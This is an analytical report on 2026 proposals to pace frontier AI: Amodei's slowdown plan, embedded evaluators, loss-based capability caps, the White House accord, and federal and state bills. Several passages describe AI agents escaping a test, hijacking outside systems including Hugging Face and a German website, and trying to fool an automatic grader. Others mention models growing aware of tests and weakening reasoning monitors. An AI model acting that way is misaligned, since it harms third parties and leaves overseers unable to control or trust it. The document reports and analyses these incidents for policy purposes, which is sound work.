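Two months later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a swarm of agents that behaved no worse than those in the attack, but were more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

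METR's November assessment supports the claim about speed at Anthropic, though Google DeepMind reported no similar acceleration that autumn. The botnet forecast is much harder to judge. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will manage tasks roughly three times as long after 6 months and ten times as long after 12. That would help a swarm keep control of computers while their owners tried to remove it. But the July agents often got in one another's way, and defenders will have better models too. Amodei's argument can hold even if the forecast's date is wrong, because it mainly requires that misbehaviour like that seen in July becomes more harmful as agents become more capable, which seems hard to deny.

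### Three steps and three endorsements

Under Amodei's pacing plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
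2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Coordination among companies depends on the industry, and global coordination depends on governments.

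Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call the same day. Of the three, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Their agreement was striking, but Hassabis had handed over leadership of Google DeepMind a month earlier, and an endorsement does not commit anyone to a particular delay. An endorsement would change nothing in the original payoff table, because racing gives each lab a better outcome whatever its rival says. It can matter if the labs already fear winning recklessly and need only some confidence that the others will hold back too. They would need a way to check that, so the plan depends heavily on the evaluators.

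### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

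The arrangement is meant for safety evidence that a lab can't simply publish, because some of it would help criminals and some would help competitors. Anthropic lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as they can share. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions, however, and it used this power heavily in METR's November assessment.

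A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. The law would disqualify an accountant with similar ties from auditing a client. Gyges is particularly scornful of Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have the force of the state behind them.

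The complaint that METR lacks authority is stronger than the complaint that it lacks independence. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's August risk report, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But METR can only publish its views; it can't order a lab to change its behaviour, as a bank supervisor can order a bank. If Anthropic decided to train a model that METR thought too dangerous, METR could warn the public, and might then lose its access.

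David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, objects more broadly that companies should not police themselves. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to make other labs admit evaluators. Until a government does, each company chooses who inspects it and on what terms. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, wants evaluators to have real expertise and run tests that others can repeat, which is difficult when the models and much of the data are secret.

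### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation with five elements:

- requirements for companies to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The November essay shifts from what companies might do voluntarily to what the law should require, which is the best answer Anthropic has given to Karpf. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't specify what evidence would persuade it.

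Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes one form a speed limit could take. After training a model that advances the frontier, a lab would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. During the wait, its researchers would have to use the previous model, while evaluators tested the new one before it could help build its successor.

A hold of this kind delays research by less than the length of the hold, because work continues with the older model. Suppose a lab's newest model makes research one and a half times as fast as the previous model did, and developing the next model would take 90 days with the newest one. If the lab must wait 30 days before using the newest model, it gets 20 days' worth of that work done with the older model and needs another 70 days with the new one. The next model arrives after 100 days instead of 90, a delay of about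 11 percent, and evaluators gain a month to look for problems. The hold therefore seems useful as a safeguard but does little to slow research. It would slow research more if the jump between models were larger.

### Pachocki's case for limiting pretraining loss

A limit on the frontier itself has to be defined by a number. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number be based on pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's figures even though they might help competitors.

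Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To measure loss, researchers run the model on text it has never seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

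OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own held-out code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This means the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent. That gain looks modest for the difference between an early chatbot and models that can solve open mathematical problems, which is one reason the loss scale is hard to interpret.

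Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50 percent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he admits that he does not know what those abilities will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of tests. He therefore wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning, the safeguard that the UK's AI Security Institute found was starting to weaken.

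Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, this limit would last until researchers solved a stated problem. The time available could also be short. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

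The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would therefore have to choose a stopping point without knowing which abilities would appear just past it.

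Loss still has advantages as a basis for limits. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A lab can measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes the model more dangerous. It also captures gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. This matters because a limit of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that each of these models took less computation than that to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

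### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. His best example uses OpenAI's losses for its models and those models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures are in Faisal's account.

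| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points less than o3. An agreement among labs not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, while a limit of 140 on the capability score would have blocked o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most.

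Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If labs had answered the 2023 letter by capping loss just below GPT-4's level, OpenAI could still have made nearly all of its progress up to late 2025. Altman complained at the time that the letter targeted the wrong part of development, and a loss cap would have done the same.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could manipulate the number. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a change in training methods could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, so a lab could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns every word containing Z a probability of zero,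 and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite, though it could still be highly capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a subtler one might be hard to distinguish from an honest choice about training data.

He also worries that if a cap stopped pretraining from improving, companies would put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, according to 凤凰网科技, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI partly attributes the Hugging Face attack to such training, which supports his concern. A cap meant to protect people from capable models could therefore encourage labs to use the training method most likely to teach models to cheat.

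### Can the two sides measure the same thing?

Each lab uses its own private code and tokens, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI has no fixed equivalent at Anthropic. Suppose two labs' models both give the next word a probability of one quarter. If one lab treats the word as a single token, its model's loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 per token for the same prediction. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike a crude version of the proposal, though its argument about reinforcement learning holds regardless of that motive.

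This problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every lab's models, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the difference in the example. Pachocki did not name anyone to run such a test or settle disputes.

The effect of a loss cap on the pace of progress is less certain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the closed labs follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and especially that they would if a cap forced them to put everything into later training.

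Halving the pace would bring a lab that improves its models twice as fast as before, as Anthropic probably does, back to roughly its old speed. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal because it would slow labs this much, though they prefer other ways to slow down. They think reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the cap. They also worry that if labs keep finding better pretraining methods but cannot use them, progress could jump when the limit ends, a company breaks it, or a spy steals the methods. Most other ways of slowing down have the same weakness, including the waiting period before labs use new models for research.

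Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. In Faisal's summary, labs would also track capability after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded auditors checking the results. This is better than a single number because a lab would have to game several tests at once, but a capability score is available only after the lab has built the model. Tests of evasion seem the most useful addition because they measure the danger directly. Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki always wanted "other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses.

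### Sacks's dare and antitrust law

David Sacks, the investor Donald Trump chose as his AI and crypto adviser after the 2024 election, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He dared Anthropic to slow down alone.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit when applied to audits, because they would burden small companies more than large ones. A team of inspectors that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the budget of a lab that spends $5 billion, but 5 percent of the budget of a startup that spends $100 million. A law could exempt companies far from the frontier. The charge is weaker when applied to a limit on capability, which would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unwise to ask for one.

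The dare to slow down alone is harder to answer. Amodei believes that good practice spreads through competition for staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If this pressure is as strong as he believes, a lab that slowed down alone might also attract imitators. But Amodei thinks the pressure works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and slowing down uses up that lead. In Gan's model of three labs, when one adopts the careful pace, the others slow only part of the way. A lab loses little by admitting evaluators, which probably explains why Anthropic did that alone but wants other labs to join it in the rest.

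Coordinating a slowdown is legally awkward, however. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, because cartels do this to raise prices, and concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Labs face less legal risk if each adopts a published standard on its own, and Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's proposal describes labs using the measure "individually". But this approach is also less effective, because each lab would have little assurance about what the others will do.

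### Would China wait?

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China would not wait. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the United States' lead, and wants to keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety.

Suppose American labs lead China by six months and China keeps to its current pace. If the American labs halve their speed, China catches up in a year. The labs make six months' normal progress in that year, so they gain six months. If they slow by only a fifth, the lead lasts two and a half years, but they still gain six months. They cannot gain more time than their original lead, however gently they slow, and gaining all of it uses up the whole lead.

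Amodei hopes his plan will give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which requires either a lead over China of at least that long or a slowdown in China as well. Export controls could lengthen the lead by limiting China's access to chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American development might slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. If the lead is only a few months, slowing down within it would allow enough time for more testing but probably not for a new field of alignment research.

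That leaves negotiation, which could succeed despite the objection. Zhipu accepted the same voluntary safety commitments as its American rivals in 2024, and China has its own reasons to fear agents that nobody controls. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauds. A hotline is a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres, but it could help if an agent like those of July attacked a Chinese company, because the Chinese government could ask American officials about the attack before assuming it was deliberate.

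### What the labs have done since

Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its top models came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Faisal reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of its concerns about self-improvement. If Anthropic's whole schedule slipped by six weeks and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, its models' time horizons at any given date would be about a quarter shorter than without the delay.

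Both companies also released stronger models in November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. Anthropic's published curve includes three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. The last scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased model from November. These models show that progress was still fast after the calls to slow it, but they do not prove that anyone broke a promise, because much of the work behind them must have begun before Amodei's September essay.

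Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's plan asks for too little, and the actions so far support him. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shortest delay that Amodei believes would greatly reduce the danger. But a leading lab chose that delay in the middle of a race, and two competitors have published measurements they used to keep secret. In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 7 December, Pachocki was still asking rival labs to agree on a limit, saying, "We must establish a stopping point."

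## The White House accord, the bills in Congress and the pace of lawmaking

The limits that Amodei and Pachocki want depend partly on governments, which may act too slowly to put binding rules in force before dangerous capabilities arrive. In 2026 the White House responded to each alarm within two or three months but created no legal duties for the labs. Members of Congress drafted bills that would impose strong duties, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

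In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares American politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in a datacenter. When he wrote this in June, he thought even the newest policies were at least a year behind the technology.

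### Early access under the June order

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, in April 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models. Participating companies give the government access 30 days before public release so that officials can look for weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

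An earlier draft had set the review period at 90 days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump shelved it on 21 May after David Sacks and some AI companies warned that such a long review would be too burdensome. Senior aides then persuaded him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. By early August officials had settled the details, and Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were taking part, according to Alex Goryachev.

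Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI, which placed requirements on developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the June order as a return to the same idea 17 months later, in voluntary form.

The review also covers only models that a company is about to release, so even a fully working process would not have included the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

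### The accord of 29 September

Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit.

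1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
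4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The internal checking team is the part of the accord most relevant to the July attack. A team responsible for confirming that monitors were running might well have noticed that OpenAI had not switched them on for the test. Other parts describe what the leading labs were already doing or planning. OpenAI had a safety committee of directors, and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord therefore calls for the most change at companies that had done the least, such as xAI, which got an F in the summer's AI Safety Index.

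None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, or a penalty for ignoring the auditors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help with the coordination problem. However, the president's approval does not exempt competitors from antitrust law.

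Sacks and Amodei interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated it as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's wording allows both interpretations, because it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

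Later events fit Amodei's interpretation better. In early October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). By 4 December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The promise initially had no deadline and gained one in about two months, though Congress has set no penalty for a company that misses it.

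### Three bills in Congress

Congress can move quickly in the early stages of lawmaking. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that the override was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called this fast for Congress on any subject.

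Lawmaking then slowed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Reports of rogue agents accumulated while the Senate was in recess until 14 September. The day after it returned, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

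By early December three proposals stood out. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, two Democrats and one Republican had drafted the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
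|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| What triggers it | Developing an advanced model; in the July version, larger developers have more duties | Releasing an advanced model | Deploying a frontier model, even only inside the company |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
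| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model | The regulator must approve a model before release | The commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | None directly | None directly | The government could require them |

The most important difference between FRONTIER and MONITOR is who bears the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, much as a new drug does. Under FRONTIER, which contains no binding federal safety standards, the regulator needs a reason to step in. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review has become hard to refuse. If so, a statute would make review stricter, but it would also give companies published rules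 under which to challenge a rejection. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says he wants a law because Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would then have to work out how to measure capabilities in a way that companies can't game, a question that divided Pachocki and Kaplan.

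The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim against OpenAI. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the draft would cover research models that never reach the public. However, the July agents escaped during a test, so a law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities also needs rules on how to run the tests safely.

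None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a large change since June. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". She also mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

All three bills have little time left to pass before they lapse with this Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who have sponsored most of the recent proposals, will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte.

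### What an 18-month delay means

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, so the wait would cover five doublings:

18 / 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32

The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Growing 32-fold in 18 months would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress also took six months to pass the law, horizons would grow about a hundredfold over the full two years. With METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, they would grow only about sixfold in 18 months.

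The curve used earlier to explain time horizons gives a model's chance of completing a harmful task of a given length that it attempts, so a 32-fold longer horizon does not mean 32 times the risk.

| Time a skilled person would need | Chance with a 27-hour horizon | Chance with an 864-hour horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99.9% | Almost none |
| 100 hours | 21% | 90% | About 4 times |
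| 10,000 hours | 0.3% | 8% | About 30 times |

Attacks that today's models can already carry out become barely more likely to succeed. Only for projects so long that current models almost always fail at them does the chance of success increase nearly 32-fold, and those projects may also be the ones that could do the most damage.

Risk also depends on how often models try to do harm, or people ask them to, and on how well the targets defend themselves. The misbehaviour in Anthropic's sandbox test was less than a twelfth as common in Mythos 5.2 as in Mythos 5. If attempts at the 100-hour task fell that much while the chance of success rose fourfold, the danger from that task would shrink. But in 18 months companies will probably be running far more agents, with access to more systems. The calculation shows how much the technology could change before the rules apply, but not whether it will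 become safer or more dangerous.

The delay exists because a new regulator has to hire people who understand frontier models, write standards, and consult the companies and the public about them. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, which partly makes up for the delay. But before halting a model, the secretary would have to know it is dangerous, and in July even OpenAI learned of the attack late. Congress could make the emergency power more useful by first bringing into force the duties to report incidents and admit evaluators, which require much less preparation than safety standards.

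### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In early September, they announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

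Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban's wording covers systems people already use. This problem is hard to avoid, because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might take effect too late to enforce. Lawmakers therefore have to name earlier warning signs, but the strongest models of 2026 are already superhuman at some tasks and work for long stretches without supervision. Signs that appear early enough to give much warning will probably include some things these models already do.

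Supporters of the bill may not see this as a mistake, since they also want to pause the development of advanced AI. But a pause on new models wouldn't ban existing ones, and people need to be able to tell which systems are illegal. The sponsors could address much of the objection by exempting models already on the market, or by replacing the list of traits with a test that wouldn't cover current models. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would apply to what a few labs do with their models, which is easier to define than a model's intelligence, but officials would still have to decide how much AI assistance counts as self-improvement.

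### The laws that already bind developers

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

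SB 53 had therefore been in force for six months when Hugging Face was attacked, but it probably did not cover the attack. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count something as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model deceives its developer to escape control. The July agents injured nobody, and they were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader that wasn't there. The federal draft from June left out deception but did not require actual harm, so it would have been more likely to cover the attack.

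The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue and orders to withdraw a model from the market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

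Europe's enforcement powers took effect three weeks after the attack and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act. They apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and most of the July agents ran on a model that was never for sale. The Act is good evidence that a legislature can write binding duties for frontier models, and fairly good evidence that developers will produce several generations of models before those duties can be enforced.

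State legislators are now trying to close some of the gaps. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California officials unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. They think it is too early to give up on policy, even though some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as next summer. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, so a state could plausibly have new rules working by early 2028. That would be soon enough for many dangers, but too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

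### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress on reporting accidents than on preventing them. The White House has agreed to the hotline that Amodei applauded, and the Super Intelligence Force has told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents within the United States. China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, already require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours.

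The speed of a hotline between governments depends on how quickly companies report incidents to their own governments. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and that OpenAI officials knew for weeks before it became public. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials could have received an angry call about an attack they had never heard of. Even if the two countries were rivals in everything else, both would gain from finding out quickly that an attack was an accident, which is probably why they reached this agreement first.

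Wider cooperation has stalled. In June, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the executive order would allow Treasury secretary Scott Bessent to explore a similar framework for advanced AI with China. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down such calls, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Countries can't agree on inspections if they won't discuss safety, so the last step of Amodei's plan has no obvious way forward while Trump holds this position.

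### The case against haste

Lawmakers who hurry may get the rules wrong. Amodei, who now wants binding regulation, thinks it would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislators at the time could have required a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that later rules could draw on the information disclosed under them.

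One rule in SB 53 has already aged badly. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold seemed reasonable in 2025, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations to train, so the law may not cover some of the strongest models in the world. California officials must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. European officials can adjust their threshold without a new law.

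The June draft in Congress had a different gap because it applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Another LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, which has raised over $3 billion but sells nothing, could train a very powerful model without telling anyone.

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid detailed rules. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress can amend a law. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The government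 would have to supervise them closely, which again takes staff and time.

A hurried law can also favour the companies that help write it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules later. He objects to passing a weak law quickly, not to speed itself, but haste makes a weak law more likely because a compromise the industry has already drafted is usually the easiest bill to pass. Legislators may then feel they have dealt with AI and move on.

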